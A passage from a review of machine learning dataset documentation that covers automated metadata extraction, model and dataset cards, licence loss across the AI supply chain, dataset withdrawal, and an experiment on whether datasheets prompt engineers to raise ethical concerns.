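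The papers that people checked had an average of 21.7 documented fields, and those annotated only by a model had 18.7. Nearly a third of this gap comes from how one field was counted. That field records whether the dataset receives continuing updates. Annotators had to answer it for every paper, while the model filled it in only when the text explicitly mentioned live updates, so it counted as documented in 100% of the first group and 8% of the second. The team also chose the two groups of papers differently.

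Arda and colleagues counted only what was in the paper, even if the dataset card had the missing information, so some of the four-fifths of datasets recorded as lacking a licence may have had one. Rondina and colleagues counted only what was on the download page, and found licences on 79% of pages but an account of how the creators obtained the data on only 53%. The two studies covered different datasets, but together they suggest that a user who reads both the paper and the download page will often learn much more than from either alone. The collection period is an exception, since about four-fifths of both the papers and the pages lacked it.

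These results probably overstate how well open datasets as a whole are documented. Many datasets on Hugging Face have no paper, and those with a paper and many downloads are likely to be among the better described. But Arda and colleagues are wrong to say that publishers complete the responsible-AI sections of Hugging Face cards less than 2% of the time. The study they cite, by Yang, Liang and Zou, found that such a section accounted for 2.1% of the words, which is not a completion rate.

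### How well language models fill in the form

CroissantMiner also tested how well a model could document datasets automatically. Twenty-two annotators compared the model's drafts with the papers and rated each entry as correct, partially correct or not correct. Each entry received at least three ratings. Of the 9,595 ratings, 83.4% were "correct".

This is a good result, but "correct" only means that the entry matched the paper, so a false claim copied accurately would count as correct. The figure also includes entries that the model rightly left empty because the paper didn't give the information.

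Of the ratings that flagged a problem, 43.0% concerned incomplete answers, the most common complaint. Another 19.5% concerned information in the wrong field, and 9.7% concerned invented information, or about 1.6% of all ratings. Some supposed errors came from the format itself. For example, annotators could not agree whether the publisher field should name the website that hosts the dataset, the conference that published the paper or the authors' institution.

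The long responsible-AI fields were the hardest. A program can usually copy a dataset's name from the title of its paper, but to describe how the creators cleaned the data, it may have to combine a sentence in the methods section with a footnote and a table in the appendix, then decide which steps count as cleaning and which as labelling. People find this difficult too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between annotators was 0.96 on whether a dataset receives live updates, but only 0.46 on the preprocessing steps and 0.45 on the analysis of annotation quality.

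A program also has to recognise when information is missing. In the 102 checked papers, 35.6% of the responsible-AI entries had no documented value, compared with 11.9% of the core entries. Arda and colleagues found that the systems tended to fill in these fields when they should have left them empty. An invented statement about bias or privacy could be worse than a blank, because it attributes to the creators a judgement they never made.

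The team also scored 24 extraction systems from 0 to 1. The best system, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the whole paper and filled in all the fields at once, scored 0.709. Newer models would probably do better. More elaborate systems that used the same model but split the work into steps scored only 0.566 to 0.652, largely because they missed information. They left 10.9% to 14.8% of the documented responsible-AI fields empty, compared with 2.4% for the best system.

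One of these systems divided the fields among five "specialists", each a separate request to the model. For the paper on MMLU, a well-known test of language models' knowledge, the specialist assigned to annotator information left the annotator demographics blank. Other specialists extracted the answer, "graduate and undergraduate students", but recorded it under collection and annotation methods.

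The best extraction system scored an average of 0.789 on the best-documented quarter of the papers and 0.694 on the most sparsely documented quarter. The length of a paper made no measurable difference. Automatic extraction is therefore least reliable for sparsely documented datasets, which most need better documentation.

Arda and colleagues suggest that the software fill in the fields and flag the doubtful ones for authors to review before publication. This is sensible, but busy authors might accept much of whatever draft they see, as the annotators probably did in one of the study's own checks. When the human annotation of ten papers was repeated with drafts by GPT-5.4 instead of Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4's score against the reference answers rose from 0.673 to 0.930, while Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. Some of the change may come from wording, since several phrasings can be right.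 The other systems' scores changed little, so the comparison between them is fairly sound.

### What software can read from the files

Another approach is to inspect the data instead of the paper. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a free program that examines a folder of files and writes a Croissant record. It runs on the user's own computer, so hospitals and companies can use it even if they are not allowed to upload their data to Hugging Face or Kaggle to have a record made there.

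The program goes through the folder in four stages:

1. It finds every file and calculates its size and checksum, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file.
2. It works out each file's format and selects the right reader for it.
3. It extracts the structure, such as column names, types of values and row counts for a table, or the dimensions of an image.
4. It assembles the results into a Croissant record and checks that the record is valid.

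Some formats require specialised knowledge. A heart recording, for example, may store the signal in one file and the sampling rate and electrode names in another. The program has to recognise that the files belong together, or the record will describe them as unrelated objects.

Al Attrach and colleagues tested the program on 25 datasets from NeurIPS 2025. It produced valid records for 24 and stopped with an error message on the other, which was in an unsupported format. For the 235 fields that also appeared in the authors' own Croissant records, the program's records gave the same data type 97.9% of the time. On 55 datasets from Open Targets, a resource for drug discovery, the program's records matched the human-made ones 97.4% of the time. All 21 disagreements there concerned columns of whole numbers that the human-made records had labelled as decimals, so the program was arguably more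 precise.

Automatic records can be wrong. When the team behind the program Croissant Baker uploaded a sample of intensive-care data to Kaggle, the site's software labelled four columns as dates, although they contained the number of minutes since a patient's admission. Croissant Baker correctly labelled the same columns as whole numbers. A developer who trusted Kaggle's labels could have loaded the columns wrongly. The comparison comes from the program's own makers, but the mistake is easy to verify.

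The user still has to type in the description, licence, creator and citation, because the program cannot infer them from the files. It also cannot determine how the data were collected or the patients chosen, and it does not detect links between tables, such as a patient number that appears in several of them. Al Attrach and colleagues write that datasheets and data cards remain necessary for such matters.

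### The dispute over automation

The main argument for automating metadata is the number of datasets. Hugging Face has more than 500,000 public datasets, and users created over 32,000 a month in 2025. Arda and colleagues conclude that people cannot write metadata by hand at this rate. Al Attrach and colleagues estimate that writing a Croissant record by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes per dataset, which comes to 8,000 to 16,000 hours for each month's new datasets.

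The work behind these totals would be shared among many dataset creators. Each would spend half an hour or less on a dataset that may have taken weeks to make, although a full datasheet would take longer. Lack of time is therefore a weak excuse for leaving a new dataset undocumented. Scale is a much more serious obstacle for the backlog of existing datasets, since many of their creators have moved on or forgotten the details.

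Gebru and colleagues object that automation removes the reflection a datasheet is meant to prompt, and software that extracts answers from a finished paper does come too late to prompt most of that reflection. Pushkarna and colleagues, who developed Data Cards, instead wanted fields to be automated to guarantee accuracy and to prevent documentation from making poor datasets look legitimate.

The two positions are strongest for different kinds of information, so they conflict less than they seem to. Software counts better than people do, and would probably have caught the conflicting totals in the datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild. But it cannot determine why the creators chose those photographs, or which concerns they decided to ignore. The teams that Pushkarna and colleagues worked with mostly wanted automation for charts, tables and the results of analyses, which would leave the explanations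 to people.

Automating the documentation of an old dataset loses little, because reflection can no longer change how the data was collected. Gebru and colleagues' objection to automation is stronger for new datasets, but it relies on a benefit of reflection that designers of reflective tools have not demonstrated. A useful study would test whether creators who start from a machine-written draft change their datasets less often than those who start from a blank form.

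### When publishers describe their own work

Few studies in this area compare publishers' claims with independent measurements. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) does, but it covers model cards, which describe trained models, rather than dataset cards. It examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face for classifying text as positive, negative or neutral in sentiment. Four annotators checked 39 elements of every card, and the team also ran the models on standard test data.

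The model cards had many of the same gaps as dataset documentation. About 68% had no information on the training data, 96% had none on bias, risks and limitations, and 99% had none on uses outside the model's intended scope. For 23% of the models, users could not tell what the output meant, because the model returned "Label 0" or "Label 1" with no explanation of which was positive.

Kadasi and colleagues claim that about 88% of authors overstated their models' performance, but the evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. About 60% of the 500 models had no reported scores, so the 88% can refer to at most around 200 models. Almost no author had specified the test data, so the team could not repeat the original tests. They instead used well-known collections of tweets, product reviews and financial news, and counted a model's performance as overstated if it scored lower on these than its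 model card reported.

The result is good evidence that users should expect lower performance than a model card reports when their text differs from the author's. It does not show that 88% of authors misreported their results, because someone who trained a model on film reviews and honestly reported its score on film reviews would often fall into the 88%. However, the substitute tests included data on which at least 55 of the 500 models had been trained, which should have raised those models' scores.

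A further test on 1,000 Reddit comments, mostly from political discussions, supports this reading. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.74 on the cards and 0.41 on the Reddit comments. Sarcasm and slang probably explain part of the drop, and the human annotators agreed only moderately on the right labels.

The study also tested whether models with fuller cards perform better. The relationship was weak, with correlations of at most 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Fuller cards correlated much more strongly with download rank, at 0.62. Good cards may attract users, or a model's popularity may give its makers a reason to write a good card.

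Claims about a model are relatively easy to check because anyone can run it on new text, and some claims about a dataset are just as easy to check. A user can count the records and look for duplicates, as Gibson and his supervisor did with the "droopy" photographs. But for facts that can't be determined from the files, such as who labelled the data, a user generally has to trust the publisher or find an independent record.

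## Whether documentation changes how datasets are reused

Documentation could change how many people use a dataset and whether they use it properly, but these effects need not go together. A card with a good code sample might attract thousands of users who ignore the licence, while a frank list of faults might put off most people and leave only those whom the data suit. Datasets can also be heavily used without documentation, as the Kaggle stroke and diabetes datasets showed.

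### Downloads of documented datasets

In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) analysed 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. They found that 58.2% had a file for a dataset card, but nearly half of those files were empty. Only 7,433 datasets (30.9%) had a card with any content, and those datasets received 95.0% of all downloads.

Datasets with a card had, on average, about 43 times as many downloads as those without. A few very popular datasets account for much of this gap, because 82 datasets received 80% of all downloads. If all 82 had cards, the other documented datasets shared 15% of downloads and the undocumented ones shared 5%, so the other documented datasets averaged about seven times as many downloads each as the undocumented ones.

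Popularity can lead to documentation, so even a sevenfold gap does not show that cards attract users. The owner of a popular dataset receives questions and has a reason to write down the answers. Other people may write the card too. Hugging Face's template has a line for thanking the user who added the dataset, and users are most likely to add datasets that are well known. Well-funded teams may also produce both useful data and thorough cards, then publicise the result. In addition, the number of datasets was doubling every 18 weeks, so about half were less than 18 weeks old and had had little time to gain either users or a card.

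Datasets with more complete cards also tend to have more downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. The same explanations apply.

Downloads are also a crude measure of use. Dolly 15k, a collection of about 15,000 instructions and responses for training chatbots, had roughly 10 million downloads a month in 2023. Automated programs that repeatedly fetch the same files probably account for most of them.

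Yang and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of a card's "Usage" section, which typically explains how to download and use the data. They trained a language model to predict a dataset's downloads from the text of its card. When they deleted the Usage section from cards that had one, the predicted downloads fell by 1.85%. They describe this as evidence of the section's "significant impact", but they did not test whether removing the section from real cards reduced actual downloads. If popular datasets tend to have Usage sections, the model would learn that association whether or not the sections increase downloads.

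Figures on licences have the same weakness. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) found that 72% of datasets and 65% of models on Hugging Face had no licence, and that model repositories with a licence were more active. Activity was highest for models with permissive licences, which allow almost any use, but even models with restrictive licences were more active than those with none. Some careful developers surely avoid unlicensed models. But people who upload a model as a quick test and never return to it are also unlikely to choose a licence, which could explain part of the difference.

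### An experiment with 42 models

A better test is to document some items, leave similar ones unchanged and compare what happens. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) did this with models in *What's documented in AI?*. They selected 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face. Each of the 42 was created in 2021 or 2022 and had either no model card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author employed by Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

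The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of November 7, 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and did the same for 92 similar models that received no new card. The comparison group accounts for changes in downloads across the whole site. If downloads rose by 10% for models with new cards and by 4% for the others, the estimated effect of the cards would be 6 percentage points.

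| Batch | Models given cards | Change in their downloads (95% confidence interval) | Change in comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% (+0.5% to +4.4%) |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | No statistically significant change |

The cards appear to have helped a great deal in the second batch and not at all in the first. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because the holiday, on November 24, fell within three weeks of both uploads and would have affected the comparison models too. Their other explanation, the small sample, is more convincing. With only 16 models in the second batch, a few that became popular by chance could have raised the average considerably.

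Combining the batches does not settle whether the cards increased downloads. A plain average across all 42 models gives a rise of about 12%, but giving the more precise estimate more weight reduces it to about 3%. Liang and colleagues also do not say that they assigned the cards at random. If the models they chose were already attracting attention, downloads might have risen anyway.

The preprint's abstract presents the experiment as one of the main results. The abstract of the later version, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2024 as *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, does not mention it. This omission is a reason not to treat publication in the journal as support for the experiment's result, though it does not prove that the team dropped or withdrew that result.

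Even the 29% rise is small compared with the overall gap in downloads between documented and undocumented models. In the same preprint, the 42.8% of models with cards received 90.5% of downloads, about 13 times as many per model as the rest. The experiment suggests that most of this gap has causes other than the cards, although a card may increase downloads more over several years than in three weeks.

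It is unclear whether the result would carry over to datasets. A good model card can give visitors a few lines of code to try the model in minutes, while a dataset usually takes more work before it produces a result. Researchers also often choose a dataset so they can compare their scores with those in earlier papers, and a better card would not change that. But a table is nearly useless if its column names are unexplained, so a card could matter more for some datasets than for any model.

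The experiment covered only models that were already popular, so it also does not show whether a card helps an obscure project find its first users. Repeating it with datasets would take fairly little work. At 40 minutes a card, documenting 200 datasets would take about 133 hours, though an outsider might need longer to find out how somebody else collected the data. Researchers could then assign the cards at random and track downloads for a year.

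### Citations of research data

Scientists often measure the reuse of research data by counting citations. In *MIRAGE*, Ather, Ather and colleagues (2026) counted citations of datasets about software development, using papers from 2013 to 2024. Datasets hosted on GitHub, a site for sharing code, averaged about 35 citations, while those on Zenodo, an archive for research data, averaged about 12.

Ather and colleagues conclude that annotations contribute significantly to the use of these datasets, but they compared hosting sites and file formats, not well-described datasets with badly described ones. The figures are worse for datasets in formal archives, though age is a more plausible explanation than archiving, since older datasets have had longer to collect citations, as Ather and colleagues point out.

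They also report higher average citations than an earlier directory of the same kind of datasets, which they attribute partly to their improved method. But citation counts grow with time, and new annotations cannot have caused citations that other researchers had already made. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about whether better metadata lead to more reuse.

### How a copy loses its terms

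Whether people use data properly depends partly on whether the creator's terms and warnings reach them. The invented apple leaf photographs show how these can disappear. The lab chose the licence CC BY 4.0, which allows almost any use as long as the user credits the creator, and it advised against using the photographs for spraying decisions. Then, without anyone acting in bad faith:

1. A teacher uploads a copy to another site and leaves the licence field blank.
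2. A researcher merges the copy with nine other sets of plant photographs. She labels the collection MIT, a permissive software licence, because that is the licence on her code.
3. A developer trains a model on the collection, releases it under Apache 2.0, another permissive software licence, and names only the collection as the source.
4. A company puts the model in an app that tells growers when to spray.

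The company sees a licence that allows commercial use, but the model's page doesn't mention the lab, the one student who labelled the photographs or the advice about spraying. If the lab later finds that many of the labels are wrong and withdraws the dataset, a notice on its website will probably not reach the company either.

A more careful licence would not prevent documentation from being lost when a dataset passes from person to person and each sees only what the previous one wrote down. Accurate original documentation helps later users only if someone copies it or links to it at every step.

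### What hosting sites recorded

Missing and mistaken licences are common on the sites where people find data. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 widely used collections for fine-tuning, the stage of training that teaches a language model to follow instructions or behave in a certain way. For each dataset, annotators gathered licence information from several websites and the original paper. They then looked for a licence the creators had given to the data rather than the code, and if they found several, they applied the strictest.

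GitHub listed no licence for 72% of the datasets, Hugging Face for 69%, and Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to code and data, for 70%. The manual search reduced the share with no identified licence to about 31%, so a patient user could have found most of the missing licences.

Mahari and colleagues report that 66% of licence entries on Hugging Face were in the wrong category, but about three-quarters of these mismatches were blank entries rather than false labels. Blank entries and wrong labels cause different problems, which are easier to see in the 432 datasets that the audit classed as non-commercial or academic-only.

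| Site | No licence listed | Listed as open to commercial use | Listed as restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 374 (87%) | 58 (13%) | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 217 (50%) | 122 (28%) | 93 (22%) |
| Papers with Code | 256 (59%) | 7 (2%) | 169 (39%) |

A cautious company has reason to investigate when a dataset's licence field is blank, but not when a label wrongly allows commercial use. Hugging Face had such a label on more than a quarter of the datasets that restrict commercial use. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook a licence on the code in a GitHub repository for a licence on the data.

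The number of restricted datasets depends on the audit's disputed decision to treat data generated with OpenAI's models as non-commercial. OpenAI's terms, which accounted for 12.3% of the licences recorded, prohibit people from using its models' output to develop competing models. But the terms are a contract between OpenAI and its customers, and may not bind someone who only downloads the data. If they don't, some datasets would not belong in the table.

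Missing licence information can also prevent permitted use. Of the 856 datasets the audit found open to commercial use, Hugging Face listed no licence for 677, or 79%. A cautious company might have rejected all 677. This is probably the best argument that better licence metadata would increase reuse, although nobody has measured how many users avoid datasets for this reason.

Repackaging also hides where text came from. Mahari and colleagues found that the original sources were often lost after several rounds of compilation, and their volunteers had to go through about 500 papers to recover them. Creators became more likely to state a licence. In most years before 2022, 50% to 80% of these datasets had none, compared with 12% in 2023. But 61% of the 2023 datasets had non-commercial or academic-only terms, up from an average of 20% in earlier years, so more restrictions could be lost when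 datasets were repackaged.

### From datasets to models and applications

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from datasets on Hugging Face to models trained on them and then to applications on GitHub. They classified the licences and checked each pair against a set of compatibility rules. For example, a model released under a permissive licence would fail if it was trained on data whose licence required anything made from the data to keep the same terms.

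The team reported violations in 17.5% of the links from datasets to models and 35.5% of the links from models to applications, but these results changed greatly when they tried other rules.

| Compatibility rules | Dataset to model | Model to application |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own | 17.5% | 35.5% |
| The European Commission's licensing tool | 12.1% | 3.2% |
| An earlier study by Jiang and colleagues | 1.4% | 1.1% |

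The gap between 35.5% and 3.2% comes largely from licences written for machine learning. Some of these prohibit particular uses of a model, such as surveillance, and require anyone who passes the model on to include the prohibitions. The team's rules cover these licences, which account for 84.9% of the violations between models and applications. The older rules were written for ordinary software and mostly do not cover them.

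The team is right that a compatibility check should include these terms, but the 35.5% may include cases that breach no licence. The method detects programs that load a model by its Hugging Face name, and such a program need not contain a copy of the model. The program's licence may cover only the developer's own code. If the program downloads the model separately, with the model's original licence attached, a permissive licence on the code may be proper.

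In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains, each with one dataset, one model and one application, to measure whether the dataset's category of licence also appeared on the model and the application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no identifiable licence. That figure includes licences that publishers had marked only as "other", so some of these datasets and models may have had proper terms that the team could not classify.

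In the remaining chains, when a dataset had permissive terms, the application did too 95.1% of the time. When a dataset had share-alike terms, which require adapted versions to keep the same licence, the application's terms matched in 4.7% of chains (739 of 15,678). The match rate was below 7% for every other category that imposed such obligations.

In the team's 2025 study, about 91% of the application licences in the chains were permissive. If developers chose a licence without looking at the dataset's, permissive terms would still appear to survive about 91% of the time, and share-alike terms would almost always seem to disappear. The figures are therefore good evidence that developers mostly ignore upstream licences, but weak evidence that they deliberately remove restrictions. The team calls the pattern "licence laundering", which suggests more intent than the data can show.

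A model's licence label may not reflect the licences of its training data. The sentence-transformers model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings, has an Apache 2.0 label, and 1,656 applications in the study use it. Its publishers list 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms. A developer would learn this only by looking up each dataset.

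Restrictions on use can also be missing from the licences of applications built on a model. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a machine learning licence that prohibits some uses. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 had a licence from a different category. The prohibitions may still bind the applications' developers, but someone who reads only an application's licence would not know about them.

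Even simple credit to the creator tends to disappear when work is reused. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* took the rare datasets that had both a full licence text and a copyright notice, and looked for the same notice in models trained on them. It appeared in 16 of 58 cases. Applications kept the notices of the models they used in 121 of 2,104 cases. The wording had to match apart from punctuation and capitals, so the test would miss credit given in other words, but permissive licences generally require the notice itself to be kept.

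The audit also found that 91.9% of permissively labelled applications on GitHub contained the full licence text, compared with 3.5% of permissively labelled datasets on Hugging Face. GitHub users usually keep a licence file next to the code, while Hugging Face users usually enter a licence name in the card's metadata. The name is easier to search for, but a full text and notice are easier to copy along with the data. The design of the site probably explains much of the difference, as with missing fields on dataset pages.

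Licences also change when developers adapt one model to make another, so the original terms can be lost at each adaptation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that licences tended to shift from commercial and restrictive terms towards permissive and copyleft ones. Copyleft licences require adapted versions to stay open under the same terms.

All of these studies can follow a dataset only into models whose publishers name their training data, and few publishers on Hugging Face do. It is unclear whether those who do take more care over licences than others. The law is also unsettled on whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. Even where it does not, the model's user loses information about where the data came from and what its creators advised against.

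### Datasets that remain in use after withdrawal

Withdrawing a dataset is the strongest warning a creator can give. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) used nearly 1,000 citing papers to study what happened to three datasets for recognising faces or people. These were Labeled Faces in the Wild; DukeMTMC, camera footage of people on Duke University's campus; and MS-Celeb-1M, a huge set of photographs that Microsoft collected from the web. The creators of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M had withdrawn them in 2019 after criticism over privacy and surveillance.

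Peng and colleagues found that withdrawing datasets had only a limited effect. Copies stayed online, and some developers altered them for new purposes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers added masks to the faces in the images to improve recognition of people wearing masks. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, hundreds of papers had relied on data of this kind.

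A paper published after a dataset was withdrawn doesn't necessarily show that somebody ignored the withdrawal. Research takes time to publish, and a paper may cite a dataset only to criticise it. The masked versions are harder to excuse, because people made them from photographs that Microsoft had already withdrawn, though they may not have known this. If a creator deletes the original page, someone who finds a copy elsewhere sees no warning.

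Derivative datasets make the problem much larger. In *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, published by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan reports that at least 20 datasets incorporate and extend Labeled Faces in the Wild. The datasheet that Gebru and colleagues wrote for the original advises against using it for high-stakes tasks. For that advice to reach everyone, the makers of all 20 datasets, and anyone who built on their work, would have to repeat it or link to it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* lists derivative datasets and models, unclear licences and poor dataset management among the sources of ethical problems. It also lists technological and social change, which can make a dataset harmful in ways its creators did not foresee.

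Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT licence, which only the books' rights holders could validly grant. A Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023, but developers had already trained several prominent language models on it, and the withdrawal did not remove what those models had learned. Jewitt and colleagues connect Books3 to a lawsuit against Anthropic in which the court found that training on books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

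### Ways to keep terms and warnings attached

The simplest proposal is to give each dataset a persistent identifier, a permanent reference like a book's ISBN. The FAIR principles already include this. Web addresses are a poor substitute because dataset pages often disappear or lose their metadata. If the apple leaf lab's photographs had an identifier and every copy kept it, the spraying company could look up the original licence and warnings.

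But people have to keep the identifier when they copy the data, and the teacher who left the licence field blank might leave the identifier field blank too. Software can find exact copies by comparing checksums, but it would miss a face photograph that someone had edited to add a mask, because the altered file has a different checksum.

An identifier should also lead to a useful page after a creator withdraws a dataset. This page, called a deprecation record, would ideally give the date and reason, specify whether the withdrawal covers derivatives, and suggest an alternative. For the lab's photographs, it might explain that the labels are unreliable but the images are still usable, which would let other people relabel them. If the page were deleted, they would have to guess why the dataset was withdrawn. The record could also help people who want a harmful dataset find it, so for private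 photographs it should probably not link to surviving copies.

Records like these help only people who consult them. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) advises users to plan for deprecated datasets and to ask about provenance at every stage of a project. This is good advice for a team with one dataset, but a team that trains on hundreds cannot realistically check each one by hand at every stage.

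Several teams therefore want software to do the checking. Mahari and colleagues built a tool that writes a "data provenance card", which lists the sources, creators and licences of every dataset in a collection. Anyone who merges two collections can join their cards and keep the original entries. Jewitt and colleagues want Hugging Face and GitHub to display upstream licences beside a model's own and warn users about conflicts. Formats that can record the whole chain already exist, but no tool fills them in automatically.

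A 2025 prototype found a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. This is encouraging but theoretical, because the team did not test whether developers would accept the suggestions. Changing the licence label also does not help a company that has already used a model in a prohibited way, and relabelling a model cannot resolve a conflict with non-commercial terms on its training data.

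Clarifying the licence terms of a few dozen widely used datasets would reach far more users than doing the same for every obscure one, provided that the people who publish models pass the terms on. In the 2026 study, the top 10% of datasets without an identifiable licence accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model trained on such data had a definite licence. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was used to train 243 models, which were used in 1,709 applications.

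Some problems need a person with continuing responsibility for the data. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* recommends sharing the work of reducing harm and continuing it throughout a dataset's life, instead of leaving it to the creators at release. Narayanan has applied the idea to the US National AI Research Resource, a proposed source of computing power and data for academics. Such a host could maintain deprecation records, track derivatives and contact registered users when it withdraws a dataset.

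The *State of AI Ethics Report* suggests that an independent steward might struggle to find funding, because academics advance their careers more through new results than through maintenance. Stewardship also conflicts with openness, since a steward can contact users only if they have registered and can enforce terms only with some control over access. Jewitt and colleagues likewise advise rights holders who need compliance to use contracts or restricted downloads, because a licence label alone will not ensure it. Giving up anonymous downloads seems reasonable for medical records or photographs of identifiable people. For a dataset of apple leaves, it would mostly deter users, and a permanent page with the licence and a list of known faults would be enough.

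## What engineers do when they are given a datasheet

Documentation that stays attached to a dataset helps only if readers act on it. Suppose a developer reads that one botany student labelled all the apple leaf photographs. She first has to notice that this could be a problem. She then has to decide on a response, such as asking a plant pathologist to check 300 of the labels or looking for another dataset. Finally, she has to carry out the plan well enough to improve the model. The best-known experiment on datasheets mainly measured the first step.

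### A jewellery chain and 171 faces

In July 2020, Karen Boyd, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, asked 23 machine learning engineers to plan a face-recognition system for a chain of jewellery stores. The chain wanted to detect faces in its stores, and later to recognise repeat offenders and identify suspicious behaviour. Each engineer received 171 photographs, supposedly a random sample from a larger dataset. *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) explains that the sample was deliberately skewed: about 71% of the photographs showed men, and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. A model trained on such data would probably make more mistakes with women and people with darker skin.

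Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Boyd had answered the questions written by Gebru and colleagues, using facts about the real source of the photographs and some invented details so that nobody could look up the source. According to the datasheet, the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and the people in them had not necessarily consented to publication. It had no warning about the privacy of shoppers or the danger of treating people as criminals because they looked suspicious.

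The engineers worked on their own computers for about 25 minutes and thought aloud while Boyd recorded their voices and screens. The interview that followed began with general questions about their plans and ended with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| During the task, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
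| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

With so few people, chance could easily have produced a difference as large as the one between seven of 11 (64%) and four of 12 (33%). Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, assumes that the datasheet made no difference, so the same 11 people would have spoken up in either group. There are 1,352,078 ways to choose 11 of the 23 engineers for the datasheet group, and 163,350 of them (12.1%) include exactly seven of the people who spoke up. Adding all the other splits that are no more likely than this one, in either direction, gives a probability of about 22%. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they rule out chance.

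The result is also compatible with a large benefit. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of having no datasheet to 59 points in favour of having one. If the true rates were 64% and 33%, a study would need roughly 40 to 50 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Boyd concludes that engineers with datasheets mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often. "Earlier" can only mean at an earlier stage in the table, because Boyd found the moment of recognition too unclear to compare times in minutes. For example, some engineers called face recognition "scary" long before they explained what worried them. Boyd could also see from the recordings who had a datasheet when classifying the remarks. This probably did not affect the main count, since everyone who made an ambiguous remark later raised a clear concern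 without prompting.

### What the recordings add

The recordings are better evidence than the totals that the datasheet helped. Seven engineers in the datasheet group raised an issue unprompted, and four of them first did so while reading the datasheet. The other three were looking at the photographs or the task description, as were all four who raised an issue in the other group. If the four datasheet readers had not spoken up, the two groups would have had similar rates, at three of 11 and four of 12. Some of those readers might have raised the same issue later anyway, but the datasheet at least seems to have led them to raise it when they did.

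Plain facts about the data prompted some of these remarks. One engineer read that the photographs were randomly selected from the website Photobucket and realised that the dataset would have the same mix of people as the site. Another read about the sampling and immediately thought of the trouble image software often has with skin tones. Two others became concerned about privacy when they read that the people in the photographs might not have given permission. A datasheet may therefore lead readers to think about ethics even without a section labelled "ethics".

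Ten of the 11 engineers opened the datasheet, although nobody told them to. Three of them complained about its length and set it aside, but came back when they had questions about the data. The one who never opened it was the only person in the experiment who raised no ethical issue, even when Boyd asked directly. One case cannot show that reading the datasheet would have helped, because someone with little interest in ethical issues may also be less likely to open it.

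The engineer who spent longest thinking through the ethical issues, at more than nine minutes, was partly reassured by the datasheet's existence, which suggested that "concerns about the data use have obviously been aired". The section on licences also reassured the engineer, at least about the law. But the engineer asked why the creators had deleted some images, and whether software had selected the photographs. If it had, the dataset might contain only faces that software could already recognise easily. The engineer also pointed out that GitHub keeps old versions of files, so a photograph that someone asked to have removed could remain available.

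This engineer was both reassured and critical, so some trust in a document need not stop a person from examining it, though a busier reader might have stopped at the reassurance. Another engineer skipped several answers with remarks such as "don't care", until reading that nobody had analysed the dataset's possible impact on the people in it. The engineer then said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," so admitting the gap was more useful in this case than a reassuring answer would have been.

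Asking directly about ethics also worked well. All 12 engineers without a datasheet named at least one ethical issue by the end of the interview, and five did so only in answer to the direct question. A manager who asks "Could this harm anyone?" at a planning meeting might get much of the same benefit with almost no extra effort. But Boyd warns that if people hear the question at every meeting, they may start to answer "no" out of habit.

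The setting probably made the engineers more attentive than usual. They knew a researcher was watching, and they had only a few documents to read. Protests over the killing of George Floyd had also put race and policing in the news. Subtler problems, such as a change in how a hospital records blood pressure, might attract less attention.

### From noticing a problem to deciding what to do

Few engineers made decisions aloud during the task, so Boyd could not compare how the two groups decided. They made more proposals in the interviews, where four engineers, all with a datasheet, suggested replacing the dataset. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, but this was one of many proposals, and Boyd had not predicted it. One engineer without a datasheet went further and considered stopping the project.

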